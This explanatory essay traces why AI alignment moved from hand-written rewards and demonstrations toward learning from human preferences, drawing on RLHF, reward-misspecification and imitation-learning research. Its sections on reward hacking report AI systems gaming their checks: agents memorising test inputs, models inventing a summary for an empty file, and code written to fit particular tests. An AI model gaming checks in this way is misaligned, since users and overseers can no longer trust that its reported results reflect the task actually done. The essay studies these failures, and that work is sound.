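# Why AI alignment turned to human preferences instead of demonstrations or hand-written reward functions

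## What are the three ways of giving a machine a goal, and who argued for preferences?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their users intend. A large part of it is telling the system what the goal is, which people do in three main ways: they write a formula that scores the system's behaviour, show it the task done well, or judge which of its attempts are better. The third method became more central to alignment research in 2017, when researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between pairs of short clips to train simulated robots and programs that played video games. Companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

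The paper that came out of that work, Christiano and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), introduces the problem using the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The robot is an *agent*. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image and the positions of its joints, and sends back an action, such as a command to its motors. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is a record of what the agent observed and did, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory, such as the two seconds in which the egg breaks.

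A *reward function* gives a number to what the agent does. In *reinforcement learning* (RL) the agent learns by trial and error, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. If r(s₀) is the reward for the situation the agent starts in, r(s₁) the reward one step later, and so on, the usual aim is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula doesn't specify where the reward r comes from. In a video game it can come from the game's score, but a task like cooking an egg has no built-in score.

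### Writing, showing and comparing

To write the reward function, a programmer has to express "a well-scrambled egg" as arithmetic on the robot's sensor readings. Christiano and colleagues doubted that anyone knows how to do this properly, and warned that a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. For instance, a reward for the amount of yellow in the pan would be just as high for a broken raw yolk.

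A *demonstration* is an example of the task done well. Someone steers the robot's arm through the cooking, and the machine learns from the record in one of two ways. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small drone that learned to fly along a forest trail from images taken by cameras on a hiker, each paired with the direction the hiker walked. *Inverse reinforcement learning* first uses the demonstrations to infer the reward function the demonstrator was pursuing, then trains a policy on that reward by RL.

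With *comparisons*, the robot makes its own attempts at the egg and a person says which of two is better. Each judgement collected is a *label*. The labels train a *reward model*, a learned reward function that predicts people's choices, and the policy then learns by RL from the model's scores. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

Of these methods, only behavioural cloning doesn't use a reward function. The others all end with reinforcement learning, which needs a reward, so most of the argument for preferences is about who should supply that reward and in what form.

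### The four requirements of 2017

Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to train agents on tasks that lack a well-specified reward function, and they set four requirements for it:

1. It should work for tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot necessarily demonstrate.
2. People who are not experts should be able to teach the agent.
3. It should scale to large problems.
4. It should be economical with people's feedback.

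The problem as stated assumes that nobody has a good hand-written reward function, so that option is ruled out before this list begins. The points the list adds vary in value.

Tasks that people can recognise but not perform are a problem for both versions of learning from demonstrations. The paper's example is a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, which a person would struggle to control. The objection doesn't apply to hand-written rewards, because a programmer who cannot do a backflip may still be able to write a formula for one.

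Non-experts teaching a robot have the most trouble with hand-written rewards, which require knowing how to program and how the robot's sensors work. They can also struggle to give demonstrations when the task takes skill. Zhang and colleagues compare such teachers to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help.

The demands for scale and economy are different because they don't count against a written reward function, which needs no further human time once it exists. Deep RL (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) had achieved its great successes in domains with such a function, as the paper acknowledges in its opening lines. The two demands don't count much against demonstrations either, since other groups had recently scaled those to deep networks. They are a problem for human judgement, because an RL agent may need thousands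 of hours of experience and nobody can score all of it. The reward model addressed this by scoring the agent's behaviour in the person's place, so that people had to judge less than 1% of it.

In public, the two laboratories stressed different parts of the case. OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) led with safety. It argued that people should ideally not have to write goal functions, because one that is slightly wrong or too simple can lead to "undesirable and even dangerous behavior". The post said the method could complement reinforcement and imitation learning, rather than calling for it to replace them. At DeepMind, Leike, Martic and Legg wrote in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that their system had taken first steps towards learning from non-experts, needing little feedback and handling a range of problems. They did not mention tasks that people cannot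 demonstrate, although that point most clearly distinguishes comparisons from demonstrations.

### Learning from human judgement before 2017

That point was at least eight years old, since Knox and Stone had observed in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) that some tasks are too hard for a person to demonstrate. The robot may have more moving parts than a simple interface can control, or the task may take an expert, as flying a simulated helicopter does. Someone who can judge the overall quality of the behaviour can still give feedback.

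In Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, a trainer watched the agent on a screen and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learned to predict the signal it would get for each action in each situation, then took the action with the highest prediction. It did not add up future rewards as RL does. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered the later consequences, so a key press directly reflects the trainer's judgment of what the agent has just done.

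Lay people could teach an agent quickly, but only to a low level of skill. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley by rocking back and forth. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. The Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game, when the other methods in the comparison had learned little or nothing. But most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent's play any further, while a genetic algorithm (a search method modelled on evolution) reached more than 580,000 lines after 3,000 games.

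A French group came to preference learning through swarm robotics. A swarm's goal describes what all the robots do together, so it is hard for an expert to write a reward for a single robot or to demonstrate its part. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), the robot demonstrated a behaviour and the expert ranked it against earlier ones. The program used the ranking to update its estimate of what the expert valued and to build the next candidate. The group tested the method on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

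The following year Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced the number of rankings needed by choosing more carefully which behaviour to show next. They tested the method against inverse reinforcement learning on two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a cancer patient. Inverse reinforcement learning was faster on both. It found the best policy in about seven rounds on the car problem and two on the cancer problem, while their method took about 15 rankings on each to catch up. Inverse reinforcement learning had the advantage of starting with a complete expert trajectory, whereas a ranking carries a single bit of information. But the work was motivated by situations in which a person can only rank behaviours, and the experiments did not test this, because a demonstration was available and a program stood in for the human expert.

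Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, gave the same reason for asking for preferences, that an expert may recognise a behaviour that is difficult to demonstrate. Their contribution was to have the expert, which was also a program, compare pairs of snippets instead of whole attempts. The snippets in each pair started from the same situation, and most were only ten steps long.

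In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues ordered four methods by how much expertise they demand. From most to least, these were assigning a reward to every possible state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and ranking two attempts. In a poster on the same line of work, *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag listed only three options (define a reward, provide target trajectories, or compare two trajectories) and called comparing the least demanding.

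So most of the 2017 argument had already been published, including the aim of asking people as few questions as possible. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as the French group's, and that their way of asking for judgements was close to Wilson's. They said their advance was scale, because they had made human feedback work with deep RL, on much more complex behaviour than anyone had taught this way before.

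The French experiments had dealt with small discrete problems, or continuous ones with about four degrees of freedom, and had assumed that the value of a trajectory was a weighted sum of a few features. Christiano and colleagues call those features hand-coded, although in *APRIL* an automatic procedure built them by grouping the robot's sensor readings. The weighted sum was still a restriction. The 2017 experiments used a neural network as the reward model, and tested it on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games that the agent saw as screen images. Switching from whole trajectories to clips of one or two seconds also helped the team collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as the French group had, with less than ten times the human time.

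Their best-known result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. The researchers judged those comparisons themselves. For the standard robot tasks and Atari games, they used contractors who had only a sentence or two of explanation for each task, so those runs are the ones relevant to the requirement about non-experts.

### What "scales" came to mean

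In 2018 a DeepMind team that included three of the 2017 authors turned the experiment into a research programme. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning a reward function from the user's feedback and training a policy on it, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The feedback could take several forms, including demonstrations. The team wanted the solution to be scalable, economical and pragmatic, but used "scalable" and "economical" in different senses from the 2017 paper.

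"Economical" had referred to hours of human time, but it now meant that training an aligned agent should cost no more, and produce no worse an agent, than training one in any other way. If alignment is expensive, developers have a motive to skip it. "Pragmatic" was new, and set the modest aim of reaching the point where people could say with confidence that new systems were more aligned than the current ones, without having to solve every safety problem.

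The most important change is in the meaning of "scales". In 2017 a large problem was one that involved many joints, raw images and thousands of hours of experience. Leike and colleagues wanted techniques that would keep working for agents with superhuman performance across a wide variety of domains, and regarded anything less as a stopgap. This goal made scale an argument against demonstrations, which it had hardly been before. A demonstrator has to know roughly how to do the task well, and they argued that an agent that follows such guidance will not typically end up far better than people. A judge only has to assess the outcome, which they explicitly assumed is easier for many tasks than producing the right behaviour.

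Success in the older sense is weak evidence for success in the newer one. Anyone can see who is winning at Pong, but people may be unable to judge the work of an agent that surpasses them. Leike and colleagues expected this problem and proposed using previously trained agents to help people evaluate the results. They offered this as a research direction, without guaranteeing that it would work.

Each requirement is a separate claim, so evidence can support one and undermine another. Knox and Stone's trainers did well without expertise, but on a game where their agents soon stopped improving. *APRIL* learned from a handful of rankings, but on problems where a demonstration would have been faster.

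## Why not write the reward function by hand?

Programmers routinely write reward functions, and many of them work. But the formula usually measures a stand-in for what people want, like the amount of yellow in the pan. A transport planner who wants traffic to flow well might reward the average speed of the cars. Researchers call the stand-in a *proxy*, and call what the planner wants the *true reward*.

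For the behaviours the designer has in mind, average speed rises as traffic improves, because cars speed up when a jam clears. But training searches a much larger set of behaviours, including many she never imagined, and keeps whatever scores highest. If one of those combines a high average speed with terrible traffic, training may well select it, because nothing in the process measures how bad the traffic is. This is called *reward hacking*, scoring well on the stated reward without doing what its designer intended.

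*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses road traffic to illustrate three sources of such gaps. A programmer may include the right quantities but weight them badly, for instance by counting carbon emissions too little relative to commuting time. She may choose the wrong measure for the right idea, such as using speed to measure commuting time. Or she may measure too small an area, so that a city that monitors only its highways pushes traffic jams onto local streets.

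Other gaps appear only once the machine is in use. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer rewards it according to the type of terrain it drives on. The robot comes across lava, which she never considered. Even if her reward function is right for every terrain she did consider, the robot may drive into the lava, because its terrain classifier produces a meaningless reading and the reward function turns that into an arbitrary number.

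### The boat that never finished

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the standard example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and trained an RL agent to maximize it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit each one as it came back. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

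An example with invented numbers shows why circling earns more than finishing. Suppose the course takes two minutes and has 20 targets worth 100 points each. A boat that finishes earns 2,000 points and then has nothing left to collect. In the lagoon, a 15-second circle hits three targets for 300 points, so eight circles in the same two minutes earn 2,400.

The obvious repair is a bonus for finishing, and in this version of the game anything above 400 points would do. But the size of the bonus depends on how long the game lasts and how tightly the boat can turn:

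| Time per circle | Length of game | Points from circling | Bonus needed for finishing to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 2 minutes | 2,400 | more than 400 |
| 15 seconds | 4 minutes | 4,800 | more than 2,800 |
| 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 3,600 | more than 1,600 |
| 10 seconds | 4 minutes | 7,200 | more than 5,200 |

A bonus that works for a clumsy agent can therefore fail for a skilful one.

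In its own account of the boat, DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, which pays the agent for steps on the way to the goal so that it learns faster. There is a safe way to do this. Each time the boat moves from situation s to situation s′, the programmer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ could be the distance covered along the course. Going forward earns points and going back loses them, so with γ equal to 1 a full circle adds up to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged. They can't correct a mistaken goal, though. If the reward for the final outcome is wrong, the best policy stays wrong too.

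The researchers used the game's built-in score as the boat's reward rather than designing one for the purpose. The example therefore shows how easily a plausible measure can mislead, but it is weaker evidence of how well a carefully written reward would work. The first remedy Clark and Amodei listed was learning from demonstrations, because nearly everyone would try to finish the course and an agent that copied them would do the same. They also thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, but they didn't report testing either idea.

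### How rarely one reward can replace another

A careful author would like to know in advance whether a proxy is safe to train on. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made that question precise. Take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under each. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

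J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward R₁ is hackable with respect to the true reward R₂ if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair of rewards is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the owner values each clean room at 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the score from 0 to 1 but leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the score and leave the owner worse off.

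That only works if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can act at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. For example, cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, scores 0.6 on average and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores only 0.5 but is worth 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the available policies include all stochastic ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. A proxy that gives every policy the same total gives the agent nothing to learn from, so a useful unhackable proxy must rank every policy as the true reward does.

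The reason is that total reward is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where F(s, a) counts how often the policy takes action a in situation s, with later occasions counting for less. Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are these counts, and each reward function is a direction in which the total increases. If two rewards point in different directions, there is always some small step that goes up along one and down along the other. The policies at the two ends of that step form a hackable pair. Looking only at policies that nearly maximise the proxy doesn't help, because there is still room for such a step among them.

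A finite list of policies leaves gaps between the points that represent them, and an imperfect but unhackable proxy can exist. Skalse and colleagues stated that such a proxy always exists as long as the policies don't all behave identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof must also exclude the unusual case where all the points lie on a single line.

Not every hand-written reward will fail. A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy would raise the written reward and lower the true one, but training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on dishes and do enormous good. That technically makes the dishwashing reward hackable, but a robot learning to wash dishes would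 not find that policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as an ordinary player's way of racing. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By that standard, a slightly imperfect proxy can be acceptable.

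The theorem is also no reason to choose preferences over hand-written rewards, because it applies to any reward function. Skalse and colleagues say that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable too, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking the policy before deploying it.

### What happens as agents become more capable

Pan and colleagues ran experiments to test whether training actually finds the bad policies. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the results with a true reward that they had also specified. Then they varied how capable the agents were, mostly by making the neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger.

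Five of the nine proxies led to policies with low true reward. In four of those five, the decline came suddenly as the network passed a certain size. On a simulated highway, for example, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway by slowing the other traffic a little. Larger ones kept the car stopped on the ramp. Average speed went up because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the people waiting to merge never finished their commute.

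Someone checking these proxies in advance might not have noticed a problem, because in most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even late in training. The team also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

The results depend on what counts as the true reward, and some of the choices are debatable. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so Pan and colleagues counted the result as a failure. Many patients would be pleased with it. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better and also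 earned more points in the real game, although some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level. Greater capability becomes harmful only if the best way to score is also a bad way to do the task, and a weaker agent may never get far enough to reveal that.

### How experts write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 RL practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The team then gave 30 people an hour each to design one under observation.

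The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither.

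Even so, 53% of them submitted a reward whose best policy was not the best policy for the task. Of the rewards, 83% worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% still worked when they were in opposite corners.

One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of the four conditions looks sensible. Each drink safely earns another 0.3, while a trip to food nine steps away carries a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way (1 − 0.9⁹), after which each step earns −1. Like the boat in the lagoon, the agent maximizes its reward without doing the task, even though someone wrote this reward specifically for that task.

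This happened because most participants (83%) set each reward according to how good the condition was in itself, whereas RL adds rewards up over time. Only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating. Knox and Stone had found the same short-sightedness in feedback from non-experts, so learning to program doesn't seem to prevent it.

Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had tried but not submitted another reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In separate computer experiments, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed after training on them. Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. A reward tuned by trial and error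 may therefore stop working when the training settings change.

Some of these participants were experts only in a loose sense. Seven were undergraduates, and a course that covered RL in depth was enough to qualify. They also had only an hour. But real reward functions often have far more than four numbers that a designer can get wrong.

The study also contains an argument for written rewards. The simplest reward, one point for every step without hunger, was correct, and any of the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added extra rewards to guide the agent, and many of them ended up with a reward function that no longer matched the task.

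### Rewards that check the answer

Developers of language models have since had great success with this simpler approach, which rewards a correct result without specifying how the model should reach it. A *verifiable reward* comes from a fixed check. For a maths problem, the check compares the model's final answer with the known one. For code, it runs unit tests, which are small programs that compare the code's output with the expected output.

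The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used RL to train a language model, previously trained only to predict text, on maths, code and logic problems. The model, R1-Zero, received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. The RL training used no demonstrations of how to reason.

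For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Training then compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives A = +1.73 for each correct answer and A = −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, without anyone having to judge the reasoning.

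On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions and began to check its work and try other approaches.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this part of the training because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking during large-scale RL. For maths, the hand-written formula was more reliable than the learned reward model, the reverse of the 2017 safety argument.

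R1-Zero was not a good assistant, however. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek added demonstrations and reward models trained on preferences, although those preferences came from another DeepSeek model rather than from people. The final stage of training combined these reward models with the fixed checks. It raised the AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%, but raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model answers general requests, from 62.1% to 87.6%. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

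Formal mathematics offers a stricter check than comparing final answers. In a proof language such as Lean, a program verifies every step, so a wrong argument can't pass by luck. Tan describes the field's rapid progress in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind trained using the proof checker to judge its proofs, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, Harmonic's system Aristotle reached gold, and it has since solved problems posed by Paul Erdős that had been open for decades. Few people could have written such proofs as demonstrations or judged them reliably just by reading them.

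### How models game the checks

A proof checker guarantees only that a program meets its *specification*, the formal statement of what it should do. Tan trained open models to write verified programs in the Dafny language, using the verifier's verdict as the reward. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from weak specifications that the models could satisfy without solving the intended problem. The verifier worked correctly throughout, and the mistakes were in what people had asked it to verify. After removing the faulty tasks and letting the models revise their attempts, Tan measured a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs used different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much of the first gain came from weak specifications.

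Unit tests leave more room for incorrect code to pass, because they check only a sample of inputs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature, but hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

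Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on the largest tasks. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an honest programmer who struggles to make the parts of a large system work together would also leave a gap. They also found that stronger models had smaller gaps, which complicates what Pan and colleagues found. The gaps were probably smaller because stronger models are also better at the real task and so have less need of a shortcut. But even the strongest models had some gap, and giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close it.

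Training on checks may also encourage a more general habit of scoring well at the expense of what users want. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty, and the grader checked only that every summary was there and in the right format. Some models invented a summary of the missing article.

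The team compared four pairs of open models, before and after RL on tasks that included verifiable maths and code. In every pair, the model gamed the task more often after RL, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was much larger in the coding situations (301%) than in the others (43%), as one would expect if the models had learned this from coding tasks in training. Anthropic has similarly said that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code to fit particular tests partly because training had rewarded it for doing so.

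The gaming can't be attributed entirely to verifiable rewards, because some of these models had also trained on learned rewards, and some of the earlier models were too weak to complete certain tasks, so they had no chance to game them. Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness, or letting it give up on an impossible task, made gaming much less common but did not end it.

### Reward code written by language models

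If people are bad at writing reward functions, a language model might do it for them. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a robot simulator and a description of the task in English. GPT-4 wrote a batch of candidate reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each and measured how well it did the task. The system then returned the best reward function to GPT-4, with a summary of how its components had changed during training. GPT-4 revised the code, and the cycle repeated. The resulting reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. One of them helped teach a simulated hand to spin a pen.

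This is the trial and error that Booth and colleagues observed, but a machine can run many more trials. It also depends on what made their grid task solvable, a measure of success that somebody has already written down. *Eureka* used that measure to choose between candidates. People still supplied the goal, while the language model added hints that make learning faster. If the measure is wrong, searching more thoroughly for rewards that maximise it will make matters worse.

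Some later work returns to comparisons. In R-star, a system by Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), a language model wrote the structure of the reward and several functions that judged which of two pieces of behaviour was better. Where these functions agreed, the system used their choices to tune the numbers in the reward. Unlike a neural network, the resulting formula can be read and corrected by a programmer. But because the judgements come from code, they add no information about what people want beyond what was already in the language model.

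For tasks that have no measure of success, *Eureka* could also rewrite the reward using a person's comments on how the robot moved. The person is then judging behaviour rather than writing a reward by hand, and the language model translates the judgement into code.

### When a written reward is the better choice

A hand-written reward works best when a program can check the result and anything that passes the check is good enough. Any Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem meets this standard. Checking a maths answer against a known solution comes close, although a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Passing unit tests is weaker evidence that a program is good enough, and it gets weaker as the program gets larger.

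The agent also has to succeed sometimes, or it has nothing to learn from. In DeepSeek's method, if all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward, A is zero for each, and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but at a success rate of one in a thousand, the chance is under 2%. When success is that rare, developers can begin with easier problems, add the safe kind of shaping, or use demonstrations to get the model started.

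Hand-written rewards are also better suited to settings where mistakes can be caught before they do harm, such as simulators, games and exercises. There, developers can run hidden tests, look at what the agent did and fix the formula before anyone relies on it. Tan could throw out the faulty specifications and train again, but a city that used the wrong formula to control its traffic lights would discover the error only after it had affected real traffic.

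If these conditions hold, a written reward saves human time and can also check work its author couldn't have done. Many tasks meet the conditions only in part. For example, a test can check whether code returns the right number, but not whether another programmer can understand it.

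## Why not show the machine what to do?

A programmer who can't write a test for readable code can usually write readable code herself, and a model can learn from her examples without anyone defining readability. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also points out that a model learning from demonstrations doesn't have to find good behaviour by trial and error, so it often needs less experience than one learning by RL, and its training is much more stable.

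Behavioural cloning treats the task as prediction. The record of a demonstration is a list of situations s, each paired with the action a that the demonstrator took. Training looks for the policy π that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(π) = Σ log( 1 / π(a | s) )

π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word, so this is the formula for supervised fine-tuning. A cruder measure is the error rate ε, the share of steps at which the policy would have acted differently from the demonstrator.

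Both measures weight every step equally, so a steering error in an empty car park counts as much as the same error on a cliff road.

### How small mistakes add up

Training also measures errors only in situations the demonstrator reached. The drone that learned from a hiker's cameras was trained only on views from the trail, because the hiker stayed on it. If the drone drifts towards the trees, its camera shows views unlike any in the training data. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further off course.

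Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and the copy has an error rate of ε along the expert's route. Over T steps, the copy's extra cost compared with the expert is at most

ε × T²

The chance that the copy leaves the expert's route at some point is at most εT. If it does, its loss rises by at most 1 at each of the T steps, so the expected increase is at most εT².

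For an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100. The penalty is at most 1 per step, so 100 is also the highest possible total. The bound therefore doesn't rule out complete failure, even for a policy that gets 99% of the expert's actions right. If each mistake added a penalty of 1 and led to no others, the expected total would be 1.

Many tasks fall somewhere in between. Imagine a car that has a 1% chance of leaving the road at each step and can't get back on:

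| Steps | Cost if mistakes stay isolated (εT) | Average steps off the road | Upper bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a milder case, in which a program predicts a sequence using its own previous output. The paper's formula for that case gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, the number expected if each error makes all later outputs wrong until a second error cancels it.

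Their remedy, DAgger, lets the machine act and then asks the expert what she would have done in the situations it reached. The drone flies into the trees, and a person looks at the picture and answers "left". The machine is retrained with these answers added to the data, and the process repeats. If the final policy has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches, its extra cost over T steps is at most uεT, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound falls from 100 to 2 if the expert can always recover at a cost of 2. For a car that can't return to the road, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

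DAgger also needs an expert throughout training, so it takes up much of the human time that Christiano and colleagues wanted to save. The expert has to name the right action rather than just judge the result.

### When copying works better than the bound suggests

Foster and colleagues argue that the quadratic growth comes partly from the older analysis counting errors per step. They instead measure the probability that the copy departs from the expert at least once in a run. This probability is the same whether the copy or the expert is in control, because both pass through the same situations until the first departure. A copy that departs from the expert in 1% of 100-step runs therefore loses at most 0.01 × 100 = 1 on average.

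This is consistent with the earlier calculation, because a 1% error rate per step is much worse than one per run. What Foster and colleagues showed is that cloning can achieve a low error rate per run with a reasonable number of demonstrations. The logarithmic loss makes this possible. Adding the logarithms over a run is the same as taking the logarithm of the whole run's probability, so training fits entire trajectories. After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the copy's shortfall in reward is at most

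8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

R is the most reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. With a million policies, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 1. If every step can earn up to 1, doubling the length of the task doubles the number of demonstrations needed. Under the older analysis, it would quadruple.

The result depends on three conditions:

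- The expert's policy must be one of the candidates.
- The expert must always act the same way in the same situation.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as the neural networks behind language models do.

Without shared parameters, the number of candidates grows with the length of the task, and the error again grows quadratically with that length. This fits with *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), which proved that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can consult the expert.

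Most real systems do share parameters, but human demonstrators rarely act the same way every time. Foster and colleagues found that when experts vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length if each step earns its own reward. A single reward at the end, such as a mark for an essay, avoids this growth, but halving the learner's shortfall then takes about four times as many demonstrations.

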